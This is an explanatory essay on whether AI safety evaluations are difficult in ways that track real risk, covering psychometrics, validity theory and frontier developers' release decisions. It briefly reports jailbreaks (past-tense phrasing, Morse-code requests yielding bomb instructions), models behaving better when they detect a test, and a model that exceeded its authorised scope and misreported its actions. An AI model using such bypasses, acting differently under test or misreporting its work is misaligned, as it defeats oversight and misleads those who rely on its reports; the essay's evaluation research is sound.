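# Whether AI safety evaluations are hard in the ways that matter for risk

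## What safety evaluations are for and what makes a test hard

An AI safety evaluation is a structured test used to judge how dangerous an AI system is or how well it behaves. Many evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, called items, with a scoring rule. Testers run them on many models to compare the models. In other evaluations, testers may put a model in a simulated office with email and a command line and watch what it does, or recruit volunteers to attempt a laboratory task with and without the model's help.

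### Two families of test

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could do, or help someone do, something seriously harmful. Typical tasks are finding exploitable flaws in a web browser and working out why a biology experiment failed. An alignment evaluation tests a model's propensities, meaning how it tends to behave, such as whether it deceives its user, cheats on a task or goes beyond its instructions. A model that knows how to delete a company's backups, but never does so unless someone with authority asks, has the capability but no propensity to delete them without permission.

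Risk depends on both what a model can do and what it tends to do. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda, describes capability tests as a way to find hazards and propensity tests as a way to judge how likely those hazards are to cause harm. How much each matters depends on who would cause the harm. When a person wants to misuse a model, the person supplies the intent, so evaluators need to learn what the model can do and how well its safeguards hold. When a model acts on its own, its propensities matter as much as its abilities. A good result on one kind of test does not imply a good result on the other. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests what models would do if they had dangerous tools, found that general capability was largely unrelated to safe behaviour.

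Developers run both kinds of test on their own models, and governments run some too. Britain's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, has tested what models know about biology. *AISN #79*, an issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, reported that by August 2026 the White House had announced a framework for evaluating the most advanced models but decided not to publish it (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). Outside testers include the security company Gray Swan, whose public record of its own tests, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, covered 17 benchmarks and 78 model releases in December 2026. The company keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data.

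### What rests on the results

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a synthesis of research by more than 100 experts, that companies and governments base "highly consequential decisions" about releases partly on evaluations. Evaluations usually inform these decisions through a risk threshold, a level of capability at which a developer says in advance that it will add safeguards or hold a model back. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a review of developers' published policies, lists nine developers with such thresholds, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. Two of the nine, xAI and Magic, rely heavily on benchmark scores to assess their models, unlike most of the others.

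OpenAI's 2026 decisions about its Astra models are an example of this. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" level of a dangerous capability until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. An internal advisory group reads one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, then tells the company's leaders whether it thinks the model is safe enough to deploy.

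In August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). By 1 September, further tests had removed the doubt. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) states that the model met the threshold and that the company had delayed parts of its development and release while strengthening protections. OpenAI released the model on 3 September. Its *Safety overview* (2026) reports capability and alignment test results side by side, and mentions an alignment evaluation that can block a model even from internal use.

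After a capability result changed one model's safeguards and timetable, alignment results stopped the release of another later the same month. OpenAI confirmed that it would not ship its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). The model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of staying within its authorised scope and one of reporting the actions it had taken, according to *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026). Lawmakers have also taken an interest, and in May OpenAI (2026) published a document explaining how its safety practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

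### From a test to a harm

Developers cannot test a catastrophe directly, so testers use tasks that stand in for parts of one. A few terms describe how these tasks relate to the catastrophe.

A threat model describes who could cause a harm, by what steps and with what resources. One threat model for biological weapons starts from a small group with no scientific training and follows it from the first plan to the release of a pathogen. The bottleneck is the step that most limits whether the harm happens. If the group can find instructions online but cannot make them work in the laboratory, the lab work is the bottleneck, and an AI model that recites instructions adds little to the risk.

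Uplift is how much more people achieve with AI help than similar people achieve without it. In a hypothetical example, if 5 in 100 novices finish a laboratory task using the internet alone and 15 in 100 finish it using the internet and a model, the uplift is 10 percentage points. If 90 in 100 finish it either way, the uplift is zero. It would be worrying that so many novices could do the task, but restricting the model would not help much.

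In a rule-out test, a model's failure counts as evidence that it cannot cause a given harm. For example, a developer might reason that a model that cannot troubleshoot a standard laboratory procedure cannot guide a novice through a weapons project. Critics, including Barnett and Thiergart (2024) in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that tests can show what a model is able to do but can never establish the upper limit of its abilities. Developers also cannot reason this way once models pass the tests. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because testing could no longer rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

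A benchmark is saturated when leading models score so near the top that it no longer distinguishes between them. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known software flaws, so a stronger successor could not score higher.

### Three things called difficulty

People who call a test "hard" may mean that people often fail it, that models often fail it, or that it represents a step that seriously limits a real harm. The first two are failure rates in some population of test takers, and psychometricians, who study how to measure abilities, have formal models for them. The third depends on the world outside the test, so it can change suddenly even if the test stays the same. For example, a supplier might start selling a ready-made component that attackers used to have to build.

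The written test for a driving licence shows how much a question's difficulty for people, its difficulty for AI systems and its importance for safety can differ. Suppose one question asks how many metres a driver must leave between a parked car and a fire hydrant. Many learners get it wrong, but a language model that has the rulebook in its training data gets it right, and hardly any deaths depend on the answer. Another question, on which few deaths depend either, shows a drawing of a junction and asks how many cars it contains. Any learner can count them, but counting objects in an image was among the simple tasks that leading AI systems still struggled with when Bengio and colleagues reviewed the evidence up to December 2025.

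A written test might reduce driving home on an unlit road in the rain to a question like "Should you slow down when you cannot see far ahead?" People and machines alike answer this correctly, but a driver who cannot stop within the reach of the headlights may kill someone. An examiner who wanted a harder test could add ten more questions about hydrants. Scores would drop, but the examiner would learn nothing more about who drives safely at night.

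### Harder tests, and the wrong kind of hard

In August 2024, Luca Righetti argued on the blog Planned Obsolescence that tests of dangerous capabilities should be much harder, and much of the present discussion goes back to that essay. Righetti imagines a chief executive who wants to know whether a new model could teach terrorists to make a deadly flu. Models already score in the top 1% of entrants to the Biology Olympiad, but sceptics reply that this only shows they can repeat what anyone could look up. So experts write questions that a web search cannot answer. Britain's AI Safety Institute did this and found that leading models did as well as biology PhD students who had an hour per question and internet access.

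That is still a test of knowledge, and making anything in biology also takes practical work. Future House, a start-up that builds AI for science, therefore tested whether models could work out why a laboratory procedure had gone wrong. The models performed well below PhD researchers. But even a model that passed might not be much use to a layperson who has never held a pipette, does not know what to ask and cannot act on the answer.

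Righetti points out that people interpret the results of these tests unevenly. If a model fails a test, they conclude that the model is probably safe, but if it passes, they conclude that the test was too easy and write a slightly harder one. A developer could repeat this until it had a dangerous model but no evidence strong enough to justify a costly response, such as pausing development.

Righetti proposes working backward from a test that would settle the matter. Ideally, this would be a randomised trial in which non-experts try to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish, half with an AI mentor and half with only the internet. Each would get $50,000, access to a secure laboratory equipped like a garage lab, and perhaps three months, and would have to find the procedure, buy the equipment and learn the manual skills alone. Righetti concedes that such a trial may prove impractical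 or unethical, and that people would still argue over who counts as a non-expert, which virus to use, and whether a success rate of 5% or 50% should trigger drastic action. He therefore asks for agreement in advance on a test of this kind, even a much smaller one.

Each test on Righetti's ladder is harder for models than the last and also closer to the harm, but the two don't necessarily go together. A test can be hard in a way that has nothing to do with what limits the harm, and its score then misleads in either direction. A model that knows obscure facts about viruses may cause alarm even though no attacker was ever held up by not knowing them. A model may also fail because it mishandles the answer format, or because testers withheld a search engine that any real user would have. The low score then reassures people about a model that could already help with the bottleneck step. In the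 Future House test, as Righetti points out in a note, the human experts could use tools and the models could not, so part of the gap may reflect the models' lack of tools rather than a lack of skill. Failing a test is evidence of safety only if models fail because they lack the ability being tested, and if an attacker cannot do without that ability.

### Failures that nobody tests

In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" that affects benchmarks in general. Performance in tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the real world. They give three reasons for this gap.

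Many benchmarks do not measure the ability they are meant to measure. Multiple-choice questions, for instance, often let a model reach the right answer by a shortcut, which inflates the score.

Scores are also poor predictors of how models behave in use. In one study that the report cites, language models tuned to sound warm and empathetic became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. In another study, models with strong benchmark results still gave unsafe or ambiguous clinical answers across more than 300,000 real interactions.

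Testers cannot foresee every way a system will fail. For example, putting a harmful request into the past tense has been enough to get around models' safety training.

The report's evidence stops in December 2025, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which appeared in August, still describes consistent gaps between what benchmarks suggest AI agents can do and the real tasks they can do reliably.

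The past-tense trick is an example of a different error from Righetti's. Here a consequential failure goes untested because the task looks too easy to be worth testing. The pressure to write harder tests probably makes this worse. An item that every model passes doesn't help a benchmark's makers compare models, so they have reason to replace it with a harder one, and simple tasks get less attention just as companies begin to rely on models to do them. This is a problem because a system that can do hard tasks can't always do easy ones. Bengio and colleagues call current abilities "jagged" for this reason. The systems they reviewed answered expert-level science questions but had trouble recovering from basic errors in long pieces of work. For an agent in charge of a company's files, recovering from those errors matters more than answering science questions.

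*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) warns that, in safety-sensitive uses, benchmark scores can serve to justify deploying a system while missing the failures that matter most in practice. Refusing to explain how to build a bomb is presumably among the easiest things a safety test could require. Yet *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes a system that consistently gave the instructions when asked in Morse code, which nobody discovered until after the system's release.

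## Psychometric theory: difficulty from the wrong source

A test score alone does not show whether a model failed because it lacks the ability being tested or for some other reason. Psychometricians have two tools for this problem. Item response theory is a family of statistical models that separate a test taker's ability from an item's difficulty. Validity theory deals with what a score means and which decisions it can support. Psychologists developed both theories for people, and the theories apply only partly to machines.

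### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

Most AI benchmarks report average accuracy, the share of items a model gets right. In *Position*, a paper on what AI test scores mean, Jo and Wilson (2026) point out that even this simple average relies on classical test theory, which treats an observed score as a true score plus random error and counts every item equally. Under this theory, a model that gets 70 of 100 items right has a capability of about 70%, with any difference due to chance.

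Item response theory starts from the individual answers. In its two-parameter model, the probability P that a test taker gets an item right is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the test taker's ability and b is the item's difficulty, both on the same scale. An item's difficulty is the ability at which a test taker has an even chance of success (P = 0.5). The item's discrimination, a, is how sharply the chance of success rises as ability passes the difficulty. If a is 1.5, a test taker one point above the difficulty succeeds 82% of the time and one a point below succeeds 18% of the time. If a is 0.5, the figures are 62% and 38%, so the item distinguishes less well between the two test takers.

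Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks*, applied these models to programs that play video games. They note that discrimination can be negative, which means that weaker systems do better on the item than stronger ones. This usually means the item was badly chosen. A third parameter can allow for guessing, since someone who guesses every answer still gets about a quarter of four-option questions right.

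Analysts can't observe ability or difficulty directly, so they estimate both from a grid of right and wrong answers. One common method starts with a rough guess at each ability, such as the number of correct answers. It then finds the item values that best fit the grid, re-estimates the abilities from those values, and repeats the two steps until the estimates stabilize.

Two models with the same accuracy can have different estimated abilities. Suppose a test has two items of difficulty 0, the first with a discrimination of 2 and the second with a discrimination of 0.5. One model gets only the first item right, and another gets only the second right. Both score 50%, but the ability that best fits the answers is about 0.86 for the first model and −0.86 for the second. Real differences are often smaller. When Jo and Wilson ran seven openly available models on eight language tasks, accuracy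 and estimated ability mostly ranked the models alike. But one model had equal accuracy on two tasks and a higher estimated ability on one of them, because that task had harder questions.

### Difficult for whom?

Only the gap between ability and difficulty enters the formula, so adding ten points to every ability and every difficulty would not change its predictions. Analysts therefore have to choose a zero point, often the average test taker's ability. If the next generation of models is two points more able on average, an item's difficulty falls from 1 to −1 even though the item is the same. Analysts can correct for this if some items or test takers appear in both datasets. But the ADeLe Team, which instead rates the demands of items directly, argues that such scales remain unstable for AI because models and benchmarks change every few months.

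A bigger problem arises if the order of the items changes, so that items that are hard for one population are easy for another. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, estimated the difficulty of items in six datasets from the answers of thousands of language models. They compared these estimates with signs of difficulty for people, such as school grade, question length and the number of reasoning steps. Most of the correlations were weak or absent. The number of reasoning steps correlated with difficulty for models at 0.49 in one set of mathematics problems and at −0.08 in another. The estimates did capture something real about models, since newer models not used in the estimation also did worse on the items rated harder.

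Most of these human measures are proxies for difficulty, not records of how often people fail. The study therefore mainly shows that people's usual ideas of what makes a question hard are a poor guide to which questions models get wrong. When experts write a safety test, the questions they consider difficult may not be difficult for a model, and they may leave out easy-looking questions that are.

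Even translating an item can change its difficulty for models. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared benchmark items in ten languages with their English versions, adjusting for overall ability. On average across the languages, 48% of items in a mathematics benchmark and 32% in a general knowledge benchmark differed significantly in difficulty from the English versions. Across both benchmarks, the typical shift would change the chance of a correct answer by about 22 percentage points for a test taker whose ability matched the item's difficulty. An evaluator who tests a dangerous ability only in English may therefore misjudge what the model can do for a user who writes in Swahili.

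### Why very easy and very hard items tell testers little

An item helps to measure a test taker's ability only if they might answer it either correctly or incorrectly. Psychometricians express this as item information, which in the two-parameter model is a²P(1 − P), where P is the probability of a correct answer and a is the item's discrimination. A test with more total information estimates ability more precisely, with a standard error of one divided by the square root of that total.

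P(1 − P) is largest when P is 0.5. With a = 1.5, an item gives 1.5² × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.56 units of information about a test taker whose ability equals its difficulty. If the test taker's ability is three points higher, P is 0.989 and the information drops to about 0.024. A tester would need 23 items this easy to learn as much about that test taker as from one well-matched item.

This is why a saturated benchmark is so little use. On 100 such items, a model whose ability is three points above the items' difficulty gets about 99 right, and a model four points above gets nearly all 100. The extra point of ability adds about one correct answer, and a single error in the answer key could hide that. If the model's ability had started level with the items' difficulty, the same one-point improvement would have raised its score from 50 to 82.

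The formula is symmetrical, so the same thing happens at the bottom, where it is called a floor effect. Suppose a developer's models gain one point of ability with each generation, starting four points below the difficulty of the items. The scores would be about 0.2%, 1%, 5%, 18% and 50%. The early models would look equally harmless and the last ones would seem to improve suddenly, although ability rose by the same amount each time. Trials with people have this problem too if hardly anyone finishes the task with or without AI help.

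A test can cover a wide range of ability if its items differ in difficulty, or if the chance of passing each item rises only gradually with ability. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and fits a curve of score against ability to each benchmark. Benchmarks with steep curves saturate quickly, while those with shallow curves distinguish models over a wider range of ability.

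Information in this sense is always about whatever the items measure. The driving examiner's extra questions about fire hydrants could give a very precise estimate, but only of how well each candidate knows the parking rules.

### Messick's two threats to validity

Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the American test maker Educational Testing Service, gave the standard account of how a score can mislead. *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) describes two main threats to measuring a construct, which is the ability or trait that a test is meant to measure.

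Construct-irrelevant variance is variation in test scores caused by something other than what the test is meant to measure. It can make a test too hard or too easy. Messick's example of construct-irrelevant difficulty is a test of subject knowledge that demands too much reading, so that people with limited English score lower than they should for what they know. An example of construct-irrelevant easiness is a reading test built on a passage that some pupils already know well. Similarly, an unfamiliar answer format can lower an AI model's score, and having the test items in its training data can raise it.

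Making a test more realistic does not remove this threat. Messick warned that lifelike simulations are full of contextual clues, and that people may respond to clues irrelevant to the construct. In an alignment evaluation, a model might detect from such clues that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would. Its good score would then reflect construct-irrelevant easiness.

In theories of human testing, errors are mostly random and cancel out over many questions. Jo and Wilson point out that an AI model's errors can depend systematically on the wording of a question, the software settings and the surrounding text. Most benchmarks use a single wording of each question, often from the same small group of writers, so adding more questions in the same style narrows the error bars without removing the bias. Jo and Wilson suggest testing several wordings of each question, though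 no set of rewordings can cover everything that users will type.

Construct underrepresentation means that a test leaves out important parts of what it is meant to measure. Righetti's objection that biology quizzes leave out the laboratory work is an example. Messick recommends choosing tasks by their functional importance, which one can learn by studying what people do in the job. For a dangerous-capability evaluation, the equivalent is to study the threat model and give most attention to the bottleneck step.

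Whether a source of difficulty is irrelevant depends on what the tester wants to infer. Messick notes that if a test is meant to predict performance in a job that requires reading, the reading in the test belongs there. Suppose a hacking test gives models a clumsy command-line tool. The trouble it causes is part of what the test should measure if real attackers would have to use the same tool. But if they would quickly replace it with a better one, the test understates how dangerous the models are.

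### Validity belongs to a use of a score

Messick writes that validity belongs to what people take the scores to mean and "is not a property of the test." Michael Kane, also of the Educational Testing Service, turned this idea into a procedure. In *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, Kane (2013) says that anyone who relies on a score should write down the claims they base on it, list the inferences and assumptions that lead from the test answers to those claims, and check whether each is plausible.

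If a new model scores 30% on a multiple-choice virology test, that score may be valid for ranking it against other models but not for ruling out harm. Ranking models by their knowledge of virology requires correct answer keys and a fair spread of topics. A developer who wants to use the test to rule out harm also needs evidence that better prompts and tools would not raise the score much, and that an attacker depends on the model for that knowledge.

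Not everyone thinks one word should cover both what a score means and how it is used. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, argues that these are separate matters and that supporting each takes different methods. Separating them helps in practice because the remedies differ. If a virology test measures reading speed, it needs rewriting. If it measures virology perfectly but something else holds attackers back, rewriting the questions won't help. On either view, a developer who bases a release decision on a test needs evidence from outside the test.

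### A worked example with two abilities

In a hypothetical example, a novice relies on an AI model for help with a harmful project. The novice must first work out what to do, which takes knowledge, and then do it by hand, which takes skill in execution. Together, the novice and the model have an ability level in knowledge and one in execution. The evaluation tests only knowledge, and its items have a discrimination of 1.5 and a difficulty of 0. The knowledge step also has a difficulty of 0. The execution step has the same discrimination as the test items, 1.5, but a difficulty of 1.

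At first, knowledge is 1 and execution is −1. The expected test score is 0.82, but the chance of completing the execution step is only 0.047, because execution ability is two points below the step's difficulty. If success at one step does not affect success at the other, the chance of completing both is 0.82 × 0.047, or about 0.039.

| Knowledge | Execution | Test score | Chance of completing both steps |
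|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0.82 | 0.039 |
| 3 | −1 | 0.99 | 0.047 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.49 |

Suppose a new model raises knowledge from 1 to 3. The test score increases to 0.99, which looks alarming, but the chance of completing the project increases by less than one percentage point. Even perfect knowledge could not raise that chance above 0.047.

Now suppose the new model leaves knowledge at 1 and raises execution by the same two points, perhaps because it can watch a video of the novice's hands and correct mistakes. The chance of completing the project rises about tenfold, to 0.41, but the test score does not change. A developer who relied on this test would worry about the first model and release the second.

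Harder knowledge questions would lower the score from 0.99 and let the developer tell very knowledgeable models apart, but the score would still not measure execution.

The result depends on how the steps combine. Multiplying the two chances assumes that an attacker needs both abilities. Jo and Wilson describe related models, used in education, in which a student can solve an item only with every skill it requires (an "AND gate") or with any one of them (an "OR gate"). If knowledge alone were enough, perhaps because the attacker could pay a laboratory to do the rest, the knowledge test would track the danger closely. A total score across several skills has a different flaw. Messick points out that in a test for placing students in algebra or calculus, strength in one skill can make up for weakness in another, even when the course requires both.

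Repeated attempts also matter. If the novice could try the execution step 20 times, and the attempts were independent and the novice could tell which had worked, the chance of at least one success would be 0.62 instead of 0.047. Raising knowledge from 1 to 3 would then raise the chance of completing the project from 0.51 to 0.61, a much larger gain than before. So evaluators cannot tell from a test alone which ability to worry about. They also need to know how many attempts an attacker can make and what resources each one takes.

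### Do the abilities of AI systems rise together?

The second and fourth rows of the table have the same test score, but the chance of harm differs by a factor of ten. If execution usually improves along with knowledge, the fourth row is the normal case and a knowledge test is a reasonable warning of danger.

Charles Spearman observed in 1904 that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others (Krakauer, 2026, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*). A single weighted sum of the scores typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance in a set of human tests. This lets examiners use hard items in place of easier ones. For example, a written exam for surgeons has no question about counting the instruments on a tray, because anyone who can pass the rest of the exam can count.

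This shortcut is less safe for AI systems. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo compare two calculators. An ordinary pocket calculator can multiply any numbers that fit within its digit limit, so if it gets a long multiplication right, it will get the short ones right too. A calculator that could multiply only even numbers might pass a very hard item and fail 3 × 5. Success on hard items predicts success on easy ones for systems that fail roughly in order of difficulty, and testers have to check whether a model is one of them.

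In *Position*, a paper against giving AI systems human tests, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) state the general requirement, which psychologists call measurement invariance. Test takers with the same level of a trait should have the same distribution of scores, whichever group they belong to. Without it, equal scores from a person and a model may not mean the same thing. Their main example is a personality questionnaire in which some questions are reversed, so that agreeing with them lowers the score. A model that always picks the same option scores near the middle of the scale, close to the average person, without having shown any personality.

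But AI abilities seem to rise together even more closely than human ones. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found a single factor that accounted for 75% of the variance. On Epoch AI's page of benchmark correlations, the median correlation between model rankings on two benchmarks is 0.73. The median is almost as high for benchmarks of different kinds (0.68) as for those of the same kind (0.79). *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) plausibly suggests that one ability may dominate because language models all start out by learning to predict text from the internet.

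Part of this pattern reflects release dates. Newer models are better than older ones at almost everything, so scores on any two benchmarks will correlate if the models come from several different years. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) studied 96 versions of leading models, all scored on the same twelve benchmarks. The main factor accounted for 74.5% of the variance that the benchmarks shared, and it closely followed release dates. Adjusting for release date lowered its share to 59.6%, though with so few models the true drop could be anywhere from nothing to more than 30 percentage points. Krakauer made a similar adjustment for 19 models on five benchmarks, and the main component fell from 90% to 77% of the variance. A strong general factor remained in both cases, so release dates don't fully explain the pattern.

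After removing the general component, Krakauer found mostly negative correlations, with an average of −0.24, which he reads as a sign of specialisation. That average is weak evidence, because when five benchmarks contribute almost equally to a component, removing it makes the remainders nearly cancel out, and this alone produces an average of about −0.25. The individual pairs are more interesting. Among models at the same general level, those that did better on graduate-level science did worse on school arithmetic, with a correlation of −0.80. Some of this may be because the best models were already close to the top score in arithmetic. Still, an examiner testing people would readily use the hard test in place of the easy one.

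The reason the abilities rise together matters as much as how closely they do. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) contrasts two explanations. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability drives performance on every task, so a developer who improves it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate but rise together because customers want all of them and developers pay to train each one. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI sees a little evidence for the contingent world in a smaller second component of the scores, on which Anthropic's Claude models stand out because they are good at computer-based tasks but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. In a contingent world, a dangerous skill that nobody trains for could lag far behind the general trend, and one that developers happen to train for could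 exceed it.

The general factor is still useful for prediction. In Zhu's study, a simple average of a model's other scores accounted for 77% of the variance in four benchmarks of paid professional work and tool use. Using several factors raised this only to 81%, and the gain disappeared with some prediction methods. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind Epoch AI's index, similarly concludes that one number predicts most benchmark scores well but cannot fully describe what a model can do. When general capability goes up, a developer has good reason to expect most dangerous capabilities to go up too, and to test for them.

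A correlation between tasks is not enough to rule out a harm or to trust a model with a simple task, because it shows how models rank against one another, not how well any of them performs. If every model failed at least nine times in ten at a task that any child can do, but the better models failed slightly less often, the task could still correlate perfectly with all the others. Similarly, the ADeLe Team points out that factor analysis does not detect an ability that all the models of a generation share, or all lack, because such an ability creates no differences between them. The analysis also cannot cover tasks that are missing from the benchmarks. The benchmarks in these studies consist mostly of academic questions, coding and office work, and none tests whether a model can guide a novice through hands-on laboratory work.

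## What audits of benchmarks find

Some researchers examine benchmarks directly, because statistics on scores cannot show what a benchmark leaves out. One approach is to rate what each item requires of the test-taker. Another is to read the papers that introduce benchmarks and record how the makers chose tasks, scored answers and justified the result. Most of this work covers ordinary capability benchmarks, so applying it to dangerous-capability evaluations takes some inference.

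### Rating what each item demands

The ADeLe ("annotated demand levels") Team rates items against written descriptions, which avoids the shifting difficulty estimates of item response theory. In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) applied this method to 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks and used the results to profile 15 language models.

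The method has 18 rubrics, each for one kind of demand. Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and modelling other people's minds. Five cover areas of knowledge, and the other two cover features that make an item harder without calling for more ability. Each rubric describes levels from 0, meaning no demand, to 5+, with three example items per level. In one puzzle, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. Working out that Sally will look in the basket may rate 4 for modelling minds but 0 for quantitative reasoning.

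A level is supposed to mean the same thing on every scale. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 100 could answer an item at level 3, and about one in 10,000 could answer an item at level 5. Zhou and colleagues have not yet checked these proportions against real people.

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, did the rating. Human raters took 30 to 60 minutes to rate 50 items on a single rubric, so the full set of 289,944 ratings would have taken them thousands of hours. To check GPT-4o's ratings, five of the paper's authors rated a sample of 50 items per rubric and settled their larger disagreements by discussion. GPT-4o's agreement with them averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good. Raters who had not helped develop the method might agree less.

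To measure a model's ability on one scale, the researchers take the items that demand no more on any other scale than on that one. They then fit a curve of the model's success rate against the demand level. The model's ability is roughly the level at which it succeeds half the time. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in a preprint with the same title, show why this is more stable than a percentage score. One of Meta's Llama models got 62% of the relevant natural science items right and had an ability of 4.3. If the test had contained 500 copies of each level-5 item, the model's accuracy would have dropped below 40%, but its success rate at each level, and so its ability, would have stayed the same.

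Once abilities and demands are on the same scales, researchers can compare them one by one. The preprint gives the example of a model with four abilities at levels (1, 2, 4, 2) and an item with demands of (0, 4, 1, 0). The model has more than enough of the first, third and fourth abilities, but its second is at 2 and the item needs 4, so researchers would predict that it fails. Comparing totals would lead to the opposite prediction, since the model's abilities add up to 9 and the item's demands to only 5. Raising the third ability from 4 to 5 would make no difference, while raising the second to 4 would give the model a roughly even chance of success.

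The published paper applies the same approach to a small DeepSeek model and four benchmarks whose makers all say they test reasoning. The model scored 90.5% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and 13.3% on the hard half of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems. Its quantitative, logical and inductive reasoning abilities were between 4.2 and 4.5. A typical GSM8K item requires levels of 2, 1 and 0 in these abilities, respectively, whereas the hard olympiad items require about 4 and sometimes 5. Whether the model "can reason" therefore depends on how much reasoning the items require. The model also did slightly worse on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, than on the easy half of OlymMATH (59.1% against 61.8%). GPQA requires less reasoning, but it was harder for the model because it also requires scientific knowledge.

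### Difficulty from length, novelty and guessing

Zhou and colleagues also rate three features that change how often test takers fail an item without changing how much ability it requires.

The simplest way to make a benchmark harder without testing more skill is to combine many easy questions into one item. An exercise of ten easy sums that counts as correct only when all ten answers are right is much harder than one sum, but it needs no more skill in arithmetic. A model that gets 95% of such sums right would pass only about 60% of the ten-sum exercises. Zhou and colleagues call this a recurrent trick for making benchmarks harder, and it makes models look less able than they are.

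An item is unfamiliar to the extent that it, or something like it, is unlikely to have appeared online, in textbooks or in earlier tests. A model may answer a familiar item from memory, which makes the model look more capable than it is.

How easy it is to guess the right answer depends mostly on the answer format. Test makers often change the number of answer options to make a test easier or harder, although the thinking it requires stays the same.

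Zhou and colleagues call these features extraneous because they want to measure abilities. A tester who wants to estimate risk has to decide case by case whether a feature is extraneous. Suppose an AI agent can break into a network only by getting 50 easy steps right in a row, without retrying any of them. If it succeeds at each step 95% of the time, it completes about 8% of its attempts. The length of the task is the main thing limiting the agent, so a test that removed it would make the agent look far more dangerous than it is. Memorisation can also matter for risk. A model that has memorised a published attack has not shown that it could invent one, but it is just as useful to someone who wants to carry out that attack. Guessing on multiple-choice questions is the clearest example of a feature that is extraneous to risk too, because real attackers rarely have four options to choose from.

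### Whether benchmarks measure what their makers claim

Once every item was rated, Zhou and colleagues could check whether benchmarks matched their makers' descriptions. They called a benchmark sensitive to an ability if its items demanded a fair amount of it (a mean of at least 2) and varied enough in that demand (a standard deviation of at least 1). They called it specific if its average demand for everything else stayed below 2.

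None of the 20 benchmarks did well on both. Only five were sensitive to any of the abilities their makers claimed to measure, and six were not sensitive to anything. The table gives four examples, with GPT-4o's accuracy on each.

| Benchmark | What its makers say it measures | What it is sensitive to | GPT-4o's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedCalcBench | Medical calculation | Attention and scanning | 88.0% |
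| Civil Service Examination | Logical reasoning | Knowledge of applied and social sciences | 73.5% |
| SAT | Critical thinking and problem-solving | Unfamiliarity | 98.3% |
| OmniMath | Olympiad mathematics | Logical reasoning, abstraction, attention, spotting relevant information | 34.4% |

In MedCalcBench, a model must calculate a medical score from a patient's notes. According to the ratings, the harder items differ from the easier ones mostly in how much effort it takes to find the right details in the notes. A hospital might want to test that skill, but a low score would not show that a model is bad at medical arithmetic.

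The cut-offs are somewhat arbitrary, and Zhou and colleagues had to translate the benchmark makers' descriptions into their own 18 categories. The specificity criterion also suits only some benchmarks, such as those that claim to isolate one ability. A realistic task, such as finding out why a laboratory procedure failed, needs knowledge, reasoning and attention together, so a good test of it would fail the criterion. A more useful question for dangerous-capability evaluations would be whether the test requires the same mixture of abilities, at the same levels, as the bottleneck step in the threat model.

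### How well the ratings predict success

ADeLe's ratings are considerably better at predicting which questions models get wrong than the human signs of difficulty that Kordi and colleagues studied, perhaps because they rate each of a question's demands separately instead of giving it one overall difficulty.

Zhou and colleagues trained a simple program to predict, from an item's ratings alone, whether a given model would answer it correctly. They measured how often the program gave a higher chance of success to an item the model got right than to one it got wrong. Random guessing would score 0.5 and perfect prediction 1. The program scored 0.84 on new items from tasks it had seen, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on new benchmarks. The researchers also trained a language model to make the same predictions from the text of the questions. It did equally well on familiar tasks but scored 0.69 on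 new benchmarks.

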